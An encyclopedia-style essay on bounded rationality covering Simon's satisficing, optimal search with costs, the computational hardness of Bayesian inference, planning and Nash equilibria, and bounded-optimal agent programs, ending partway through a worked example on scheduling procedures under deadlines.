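# Bounded rationality and computationally limited agents

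## What can be asked of an agent that cannot compute the best choice?

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited information, time, memory and computing power make decisions, and how they ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one whose abilities a real organism could have. Researchers in economics, computer science, psychology and game theory have since taken up the idea and applied it to agents including people, animals, firms and computer programs.

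The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent that always finds the best available action, which no finite agent can do. Either this theory remains the standard and every finite agent falls short of it, or limited agents need a standard of their own.

### The ideal agent

The standard theory deals with choices among prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed:

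V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Suppose an agent is offered a coin toss that loses €10 or wins €20, and a second gamble with the same stakes but a two-in-three chance of losing. If utility equals euros, the coin toss is worth ½(−10) + ½(20) = 5 and the second gamble is worth ⅔(−10) + ⅓(20) = 0, so the agent takes the coin toss. But utility need not equal money. Someone who would go hungry without the €10 might give losing it a utility of −30. The coin toss is then worth −5, and it is better to refuse both gambles.

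The usual reason for maximising this quantity is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose that an agent can compare any two prospects, and that its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R. Suppose also that for any three prospects in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Finally, suppose that mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

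Probabilities have to change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing them. The new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

A woman selling her house thinks a strong market and a weak one are equally likely. The share of offers that would exceed her target is 60% in a strong market and 20% in a weak one. The first offer exceeds it. Her probability of a strong market should now be (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

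She also faces a sequence of choices, since refusing today's offer means waiting for tomorrow's. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of such problems with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history. The value V(s) of being in state s and choosing optimally from then on satisfies

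V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where R is the immediate reward for action a, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum in each. The seller cannot see whether the market is strong or weak, which makes her problem partially observable: she has to act on her probabilities for the hidden state and update them with each offer.

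### What the ideal takes for granted

Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that these rules place severe demands on the agent. It must know its options, specify every outcome exactly, with no unanticipated consequences, attach a payoff to each outcome, and rank them all consistently. If it maximises expected utility, it also needs probabilities. It must do the calculation without using any resources. Simon found no evidence that people do or can perform these computations in choices of any complexity, although he granted that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious.

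A less visible demand is logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it believes. Even checking one's beliefs for consistency is infeasible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats an estimate by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak that only 140 logically independent beliefs can be true or false in 2¹⁴⁰ (about 1.4 × 10⁴²) combinations, which a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check.

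In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory of subjective probability, illustrated the problem with a bet on a remote digit of π. Suppose a ticket pays €10 if the digit is a 7, and computing the digit would take €1,000 of machine time. A sensible person would treat the ten digits as equally likely and pay up to €1 for the ticket. The theory rules this out because it requires an agent to know all the logical consequences of what it knows. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the agent must give "the digit is a 7" a probability of either 1 or 0. To comply, the person would have to spend a hundred times the prize on computing the digit. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the same problem arises for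 logical consequence in general.

Several people have tried to answer Savage. The British statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds it. An agent can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this replaces a question about arithmetic with a guessing game with another person. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept omniscience as the standard and devised an index of how incoherent an agent's probabilities are. Peter Walley gave up more of the ideal with his notion of apparent possibility, under which an event counts as possible until the agent discovers that it contradicts the agent's information, so what is possible depends on which checks the agent has run.

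How seriously Savage's bet undermines the theory depends on what the theory is for. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the decisions people make. A normative theory supplies the standard for evaluating decisions. A prescriptive theory recommends what a particular kind of agent should do, given both that standard and the agent's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these differences with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers, determine what counts as a correct sum, but they do not describe how children add and are useless as a method for teaching them to do so. A psychologist who studies how children add still needs the standard to recognise a mistake.

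"Compute the digit" is plainly bad advice. Someone could still defend omniscience as a normative ideal that real agents approximate, much as physicists first describe motion without friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this defence along with the reply that physicists later add friction and get a better model, whereas philosophers who theorise about ideal agents often treat their results as final. The analogy is also weak because imitating the ideal more closely can make a limited agent worse off. In the bet on π, a person who carries out half of the computation has come closer to what the ideal agent does, but has spent €500 and knows nothing more about the digit.

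### Simon's satisficing agent

In Simon's 1955 alternative, the agent first simplifies the payoffs by sorting outcomes into satisfactory, worth 1, and unsatisfactory, worth 0. It then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and it needs detailed information only about the actions that look promising. When it examines options one at a time, it satisfices, Simon's word for taking the first option that meets a preset standard instead of searching for the best one. That standard is the agent's aspiration level.

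A chess player can save a lot of work by looking for a "clearly won" position, and then for a move that forces it, instead of computing a precise score for every position. Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. He noted that the method saves work only in games where a fair share of the positions that are in fact won can be recognised as won.

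A house seller can treat any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory, even though she would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon's main answer to this objection was that she may never have both offers in front of her at once. Offers arrive one at a time, and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next, so a yes-or-no test is what she needs. The method also works for goals that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

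A fixed standard fails if no option meets it, so Simon let the aspiration level move. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a long run of failures eventually makes some option acceptable. The agent can also respond to failure by considering more options. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening its search rather than lowering its aspiration level. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) restates the scheme as an algorithm for managers' search that includes both adjustments.

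The 1955 paper was about the organism, and Simon promised a sequel about its environment. It appeared in 1956 and took up the question of how simple a choosing mechanism could be and still produce adaptive behaviour. Simon imagined a creature with a single need, food, on a branching network of paths with food at a few random junctions. It sees v moves ahead and can make H moves between meals before it starves. It wanders until food comes into view, then goes and eats. If a fraction p of the junctions hold food and d paths lead on from each, every move brings about dᵛ new junctions into view. The chance that it starves before it finds a meal is then about

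(1 − p)^(dᵛ(H − v))

A creature that has no utility function and never compares two alternatives can still be very unlikely to starve. Suppose it searches branching paths where one junction in 10,000 has food and ten paths lead on from each junction. If it can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to spot food before it is too late to reach it, its probability of starving before a given meal is about 0.00005. If it can see only two moves ahead and nothing else changes, the probability rises to about 0.37. Whether so simple a rule is good enough depends on how far the creature can see and how long it can go without eating, relative to how the food is spaced.

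In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon returned to this point with the example of an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular enough to pass for an expert skier's track, but the irregularity comes from the dunes and pebbles, and the ant itself may be quite simple. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the environment and the computational abilities of the actor. A researcher who studies only one of the two cannot explain the behaviour. The psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) consider this fit between mind and environment the most promising way to read Simon's bounds, and their work on simple heuristics (decision rules that skip part of the information or the computation) starts from it. They contrast it with another reading, which Simon himself sometimes endorsed, that treats the results of limited thinking as errors against a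 rational standard.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two standards of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals within the limits set by its conditions and constraints. It is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. His example was finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Substantive rationality concerns the diet, which has only one right answer given the prices and requirements, while procedural rationality concerns the method of finding it. An omniscient being would need no method, but for everyone else the method can be the only useful topic, because some problems have a best answer that nobody can compute once the problem grows large. The standard example is finding the shortest route through many cities.

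### A search with a price on every look

A small example shows the disagreement with the standard theory precisely. An agent receives offers drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and each new offer costs 0.02 to see. The agent may look at as many offers as it likes before accepting one.

Suppose that it holds an offer worth z. One more look improves on z only if the new offer x is larger, and the expected improvement is the integral of (x − z) from z to 1, which is (1 − z)²/2. Looking again pays as long as this exceeds 0.02. The best stopping standard therefore solves

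(1 − z)²/2 = 0.02

which gives z = 0.8. One offer in five exceeds 0.8, so the agent expects to look five times and pay 0.1. The offer that it accepts lies between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9, for a net value of 0.8. That the net value equals the standard is no accident. In the appendix to his 1955 paper Simon derived the same property for the house seller: her best acceptance price equals what she can expect to get if she refuses and carries on.

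An agent that always examines 20 offers and takes the best does much worse. The best of 20 averages 20/21, or about 0.95, but examining them costs 0.4, leaving about 0.55. The best fixed number of offers to examine is six, which still nets only about 0.74 because the agent must keep searching even after an early offer of 0.97. Other stopping standards give the following results.

| Stopping standard | Expected looks | Net value |
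|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −1.01 |

An agent whose threshold for accepting an offer is roughly right does almost as well as it would with the best threshold. Setting the threshold too high is more dangerous than setting it too low, and an agent that holds out for something close to the best possible offer ends up with a net loss.

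### Is satisficing only optimisation with search costs?

Many economists would say the example shows that satisficing is ordinary optimisation. The agent that stops at 0.8 maximises expected utility once the utility lost to searching is counted. This reading goes back to George Stigler's 1961 work on the economics of information, and economists still commonly treat bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints. The reading also fits Milton Friedman's view that a theory need only predict behaviour. On his view, the agent need not solve the equation for z, as long as it acts as if it had.

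Simon had anticipated the argument. He wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if payoffs and the costs of finding options were measurable on one scale, but his central claim was that the organism does not in general know these costs. The house seller, for example, only has to compare each offer with her acceptance price once she has set it. To set it optimally, however, she needs nearly complete information about the probability distribution of offers in every later period. Simon suggested that a seller without that information will start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and adjust the price until she gets an offer she accepts, without calculating any probabilities.

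The difference matters when the agent is wrong about the market. Suppose offers actually range only from 0 to 0.7. An agent that sticks to the standard of 0.8 it worked out for the first market never stops searching. An agent that starts at 0.8, lowers its standard by 0.05 after each refusal and cannot return to a refused offer nets about 0.44, compared with 0.53 for a fully informed agent. In the original market, this second agent nets about 0.77, slightly less than the optimiser's 0.80, but it can still cope when the optimiser's assumptions are wrong.

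A defender of Stigler's reading can rightly answer that the comparison is unfair, because a proper optimiser would also lower its standard after poor offers. It would be unsure of the market from the start, hold probabilities over the possible distributions and update them by Bayes' theorem. Judged by its own probabilities, it would do at least as well on average as any simple rule for lowering the standard. But it has to know and compute more than the agent it replaces, and the improved model leaves out the time and effort this extra computation takes. Good's "type II" rationality includes them by counting deliberation against expected utility, but the agent then faces a harder problem than the one it began with. Simon conceded that satisficing procedures can formally count as optimal if the effort of computation is weighed against its marginal return. He thought the important difference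 remained, since the practical task had become devising procedures that an agent can actually carry out.

Optimisation can itself be one of those procedures. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, described two ways to satisfice: find the optimum in a simplified world, or find a good enough solution in a more realistic one. He and three colleagues had taken the first approach to scheduling factory production. They approximated the firm's costs by a quadratic function, which made the optimum easy to compute, and expected the result to be a good decision in the real factory without claiming it was the best. Similarly, if an agent merely assumes that offers are uniform, the standard of 0.8 is optimal in its simplified model but may not be the best for the offers it actually receives.

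As descriptions of behaviour, the two readings are hard to tell apart from people's choices alone. People buy less of a good when its price rises, and economists often cite this as support for utility maximisation. Gary Becker, a champion of the classical theory, showed in 1962 that many other decision rules produce the same pattern, because a price rise shrinks what people can afford however they choose. Simon argued that no known fact about aggregate behaviour requires maximisation to explain it, and that researchers should study decisions directly. In the search example, a run of poor offers leads both the Bayesian optimiser and Simon's adjusting agent to lower their standards, so an observer who sees only which offers they accept may not be able to tell the two apart. Evidence of what each agent looked at and worked out before it stopped could distinguish them.

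Stigler's reading fits least well when an agent has several goals and no rate for trading one against another. We can calculate z because the offers and the looks are in the same units. Simon's job seeker has a minimum salary, a minimum level of prestige and a limit on bad weather, but no weights for combining them. An economist can supply weights and compute an optimum, but the optimum changes with the weights, and the job seeker's own preferences don't determine which weights are right.

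## How hard is it to compute the ideal answer?

The best stopping standard in the search example came from one equation with one unknown. Most decisions involve many uncertain facts, and the work grows very quickly as their number increases. A full joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values the variables can take. For n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and because the probabilities sum to 1, it takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to specify them. A doctor who considers 30 diseases and symptoms in total would need more than a billion numbers, and each further symptom would roughly double that.

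A Bayesian network avoids most of this storage. It is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from its "parents", the variables that directly influence it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. If no variable has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers, so the doctor needs at most 240 in total. But the doctor still has to work out what those numbers imply about a particular patient.

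### What a hardness result means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the input size n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means at most Cnᵏ steps for fixed C and k. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an input of size 100 takes 10 microseconds if the algorithm needs n² steps, and about 40 trillion years if it needs 2ⁿ.

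The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, where the formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Checking one assignment is easy, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ of them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The usual way to prove this is to show how to translate any SAT formula quickly into the new problem. Most researchers believe that SAT has no fast algorithm, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

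These are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both correct and fast on every instance, but one may still be fast on nearly all the instances that arise in practice. The results also describe how running time grows with problem size, not how long a problem of a particular size takes. Liu (2026) points out in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that an exponential algorithm can be quick on small problems and a polynomial one can be too slow to use.

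### Inference

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a SAT problem, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. For example, a network can encode the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" by treating A, B and C as independent fair coins. Each bracket has a node that is true exactly when the bracket is, and a final node is true when both brackets are. Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the final node is true with probability 4/8. For any formula with n variables, this probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. It is above zero if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so anyone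 who could compute it quickly could solve SAT quickly.

Diagnosis often calls for the most probable combination of values instead of a probability. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, showed that finding that combination is no easier in general, even when the description of the network grows only linearly with the number of variables.

An agent might settle for an approximate probability. If the true probability is p, an estimate could be accurate in an absolute sense, within ε of p, or in a relative sense, between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that finding either kind of estimate is NP-hard. The relative case follows from Cooper's encoding, because a relative estimate is zero when p is zero and positive otherwise.

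The proof for absolute error needs another step. Suppose an algorithm could estimate, with an error below ½, the probability that A is true given that the final node is true. If the estimate is at least ½, the real probability is above 0, so some satisfying assignment has A true. If the estimate is below ½, the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment has A false. The algorithm can then be run again with A fixed at that value to choose a value for B, and so on. After n estimates every variable has a value, and the resulting assignment satisfies the formula if any assignment does. Even an estimate that may be off by 0.49, which is almost useless as a probability, would therefore be enough to solve SAT. Under assumptions that most complexity theorists accept, the problem is also hard for randomised algorithms that may occasionally fail, which matters for methods that estimate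 probabilities by sampling.

Some networks are much easier. The hardness depends on extreme probabilities, such as the 0s and 1s in the encoding's bracket nodes. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, gave a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the network has no such extreme values. The condition depends on the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability that a variable's value can have as its parents change. This ratio is 9 for a smoke alarm that sounds with probability 0.9 in a fire and 0.1 otherwise, and infinite for a bracket node.

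The shape of the network also matters. Treewidth measures how far the network is from being a tree, after all the parents of each variable are joined to one another and the direction of the arrows is ignored. A chain of 30 variables has a treewidth of 1, and an algorithm can pass along it one link at a time, handling 29 small tables with 116 entries in total instead of a billion combinations. Standard methods take time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved a partial converse, that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof assumes that SAT takes exponential time even when each bracket has only three variables, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. They left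 open whether some other structural property makes particular classes of network easy.

### From probabilities to actions

An agent has to choose an action, and it can often choose well without a precise probability. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 40% doesn't need to know whether it is 70% or 90%.

Liu asked whether this makes the problem easier. In Liu's model, the possible states, actions, prior probabilities and utilities are fixed, and the agent receives a signal and a full description of the process that generated it. For example, an investor may understand how a company's condition, its accounts, its managers' choices and its auditors' procedures produce the published report, without knowing how likely each report is in each condition. Simulating the process is easy, but finding the probability of one report can require adding up the probabilities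 of exponentially many ways to produce it.

Liu proved that, assuming P ≠ PP, no polynomial-time method picks the best action after every signal from every such process, unless one action is best in every state, which makes the choice trivial. A typical problem in the class PP asks whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. For any formula, Liu constructs a process with two possible signals. If more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, one of these signals puts the agent's probabilities on one side of the point where the best action changes; otherwise, it puts them on the other side. Choosing the best action after that signal therefore reveals whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

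The hard cases in this construction are near ties, where a wrong choice loses almost no payoff, so the results on approximate choice matter more. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two actions, and the action that matches the state yields 1 while the other yields ½. An agent that ignores the signal and always takes the same action gets at least half of the best available payoff after every signal. According to Liu's results, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee a larger fraction after every signal unless P = NP. Averaged over signals, this agent gets at least three quarters of the optimum. Guaranteeing more than that for every process is also intractable, under a stronger assumption that several cryptosystems rely on.

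The average guarantee is feasible when there are few possible signals. The agent can simulate the process many times in each state, count how often each signal occurs, and choose the action that did best for the signal it actually received. In the two-state example with ten possible signals, Liu's bound implies that about 1,900 simulations per state are enough to reach 90% of the optimum with 95% confidence. If the signal can be any string of 30 bits, the bound rises to about 130 billion simulations per state.

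### Planning

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies how hard it is to compute an optimal policy for an MDP. If the agent can see the state, this takes time polynomial in the number of states, but a world described by 30 yes-or-no features already has about a billion states. The problem is also among the hardest in P, so massively parallel computing probably cannot speed it up much.

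Computing the best action is even harder when the agent cannot see the state, because that action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. After 50 steps with two possible observations each, there are about 10¹⁵ histories to plan for. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partially observable problem over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since an algorithm can try every candidate solution in turn and reuse the same memory.

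The proof uses a planning problem in which the agent sets some of the variables of a formula and coin tosses set the others. At the start, one bracket of the formula is selected at random without being revealed to the agent, which incurs a penalty if that bracket turns out false. Because any bracket might be selected, the agent can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if it has a strategy that makes the whole formula true however the coins land. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

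One response is to consider only plans short enough for the agent to store. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this lowers the complexity class but leaves the problem hard. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is as hard as the majority problem for formulas. Accepting an approximately optimal policy isn't enough either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum, unless certain complexity classes that researchers believe are different are in fact the same.

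Some planning problems become undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however much time and memory it has. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this for the problem of deciding whether any plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They used a result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that move at random among a finite number of states as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can always determine whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above the threshold. Planning for an agent that observes nothing useful has the same form, with actions as the letters and the plan as the string. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013) use the same correspondence in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*.

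Rote (2024) showed in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* that the problem remains undecidable even for one fixed automaton with only 11 states, where only the starting probabilities vary. Eleven states are enough because their probabilities can store a string of any length as the digits of a fraction.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* shows that undecidability persists when the agent discounts later rewards, but it has limited practical importance in this case. If rewards are at most 1 and each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, everything after the first 88 steps adds less than 0.001. An agent that accepts an error of that size can ignore the later steps, which leaves a finite problem that may still be far too large to solve.

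All these results assume that the agent knows how its world works. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has to learn this from its observations. It considers every computer program that could be producing them and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs will ever produce an output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps. It needs about t · 2ˡ steps for every action.

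### Equilibrium

When the outcome depends on other people's choices, the usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each option a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Because an equilibrium always exists, computer scientists study how hard it is to find one, and they classify that problem using a different complexity class, PPAD.

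A typical PPAD problem concerns an enormous graph in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The solver receives a point where a path begins and a short program that computes the neighbours of any point. The task is to find any other endpoint, and at least one exists because the path must end somewhere. Following the path always works but may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

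Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD for games with three or more players. They allowed a tiny error because equilibria in these games can involve irrational numbers. Their proof uses small games that do arithmetic. In one, a player's equilibrium probability of choosing an option must equal the sum of two other players' probabilities. They linked many of these into one game whose equilibria encode an endpoint of the path. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended the result to two players. They also showed that no algorithm finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the required precision, unless every PPAD problem is easy.

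This challenges the use of equilibrium as a prediction. The computer scientist Kamal Jain argued that if a laptop cannot find an equilibrium, neither can a market. The challenge does not apply to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because linear programming finds an equilibrium in these games in polynomial time. The evidence that PPAD problems are hard is also weaker than the evidence that NP-hard problems are.

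### Do the worst cases matter?

Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because formulas from real circuits have structure that the solving programs exploit. Liu likewise stresses that the signal-processing results do not mean that every signal is hard to interpret. But an agent with an opponent may not be able to count on easy cases. Cryptography depends on being able to produce hard instances deliberately, and Liu suggests that a sender could try to make information hard for a limited receiver to extract.

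Cognitive scientists who model the mind as performing Bayesian inference often answer the hardness results by supposing that the brain only approximates it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in 2011 that approximation alone does not remove the hardness. Dagum and Luby, for example, proved that computing even very poor estimates is intractable for arbitrary networks. An approximation can be efficient only if it exploits some restriction on the problems to be solved, so a psychological theory that relies on approximation should state the restriction.

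Van Rooij had defended a broader principle in 2008, the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people can have only those cognitive capacities that a system with limited computational resources could realise. On this view, a theory that has the mind solving an intractable problem is wrong or incomplete. Earlier writers had equated "tractable" with "polynomial time", which van Rooij considered too strict. She proposed fixed-parameter tractability, where the running time may be exponential in some feature k of the problem but must be polynomial in its overall size n. For example, if the running time is 2ᵏ · n, a problem with k = 5 and n = 1,000 takes only 32,000 steps. Inference in networks of low treewidth is tractable in this sense.

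Critics object that the brain is not an ordinary computer, since billions of neurons work in parallel. But even if 86 billion neurons made an exhaustive search 86 billion times faster, it could cover only 36 more yes-or-no variables in the same time. A better objection is that people face small problems, for which growth rates are irrelevant, and that they make mistakes, so a theory need not assume they always find the right answer. Van Rooij can accept both points, but they change the theory being tested. If people solve only small or specially structured problems, the theory should specify those limits, and if they use a shortcut that often fails, it should describe the shortcut.

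The thesis is most useful when it identifies such limits. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues analysed a Bayesian model of how people infer someone's goals from their actions. They found that the inference is intractable in general if the person may be pursuing many goals at once, but tractable if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest. Experiments could test the resulting prediction that observers should cope well with many simultaneous goals when the actions make one explanation stand out, but struggle when several remain plausible.

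## What is the best program for a given machine?

The hardness results rule out an agent that quickly finds the best action in every large problem, but we can still compare the agents that are possible. A finite computer can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other at a given task. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed that artificial intelligence should aim for such a program.

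### Four standards of rationality

Perfect rationality, which Good called type I rationality, is the classical standard of maximising expected utility at every instant. A perfectly rational chess player would find the best move without using any time on its clock, which no computer can do.

An agent with calculative rationality eventually returns the action that was best when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and then picks the best move is rational in this sense, and it is easy to write. Russell and Subramanian point out that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Early AI researchers often designed calculatively rational systems and then looked for ways to speed them up.

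For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent carries out whichever sequence of computations, ending in an action, gives the highest utility after accounting for the time and other resources used in computing. Russell and Subramanian take this to be what Good meant by type II rationality. A type II chess player with one minute per move, for example, would examine exactly those continuations that lead it to the best move within the minute.

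But deciding which continuations to examine is often harder than choosing a move. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the same difficulty in economics. John Conlisk argued in 1996 that economists should replace a decision problem P with a larger problem F(P) that includes the cost of deliberating about P. But solving F(P) also takes deliberation, so the agent should solve F(F(P)) instead, and so on without end. Most models that include deliberation costs stop at F(P) and ignore the deliberation needed to solve it.

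A program is bounded optimal if its average performance in the given environments is at least as good as that of any other program its machine could run. This ends the regress, because the time a program spends deciding what to think about is part of its running time and so affects its score. The best program may or may not reason about its own reasoning, depending on whether doing so improves its score. Eric Horvitz introduced the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. Game theorists had already made a similar move from actions to programs when they studied games between machines with limited memory.

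The change also makes sense for a designer, who can influence an agent's actions and computations only through its program. Russell and Subramanian compare it to the shift in ethics from judging single acts by their consequences to judging general rules. Critics of rule-based ethics ask why anyone should follow the best rule when breaking it would do more good. This complaint has less force against bounded optimality, because a program that could detect such exceptions with little enough computation to benefit from them would already count as the better program.

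### The definition

An agent function f gives an action for every possible history of observations. It describes behaviour without saying how anything produces it. An architecture M is a machine that runs programs and connects them to the world, and L_M is the set of programs it can run. At each time step, M executes a limited number of instructions from a program l, updates the program's internal state and outputs an action. The action may be to do nothing while the program is still working. Running l on M therefore produces one particular agent function, written Agent(l, M), and the feasible set contains all the functions that M can produce in this way:

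Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output. It is feasible only if some program running on machine M gives that output on time. As a result, far fewer functions are feasible than computable.

A utility function scores the sequence of states that the environment passes through. It belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain any representation of it. The value of a program in a particular environment E is the score of the history that results from running it there. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, the program's value over the whole set **E** is an average weighted by probability:

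V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

Perfect rationality requires the function with the highest value among all agent functions, and this function usually lies outside the feasible set. A bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L_M

where "argmax" means the program for which the value is highest. Because L_M is finite, there is always at least one. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best average result against a given population of opponents under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one it is.

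Bounded optimality goes further than the optimal stopping standard in the search example because it compares every design the machine can run, including those without an aspiration level. In the search example, 0.8 was the best threshold for an agent already designed to stop at a threshold. Russell and Subramanian criticise work in Simon's tradition for this restriction. Researchers could sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, but they left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

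### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of agents. The agent faces a series of separate episodes and ends each one by acting. It has several procedures that each recommend an action. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the agent takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

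Suppose that there are three procedures, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The best program depends on how time matters:

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | Deadline uniform on 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
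| First, then third | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If the agent knows that the deadline is at 6 seconds, it should run the second procedure, the best one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second of running time carries a fixed penalty, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. In both cases the agent needs to run only one procedure.

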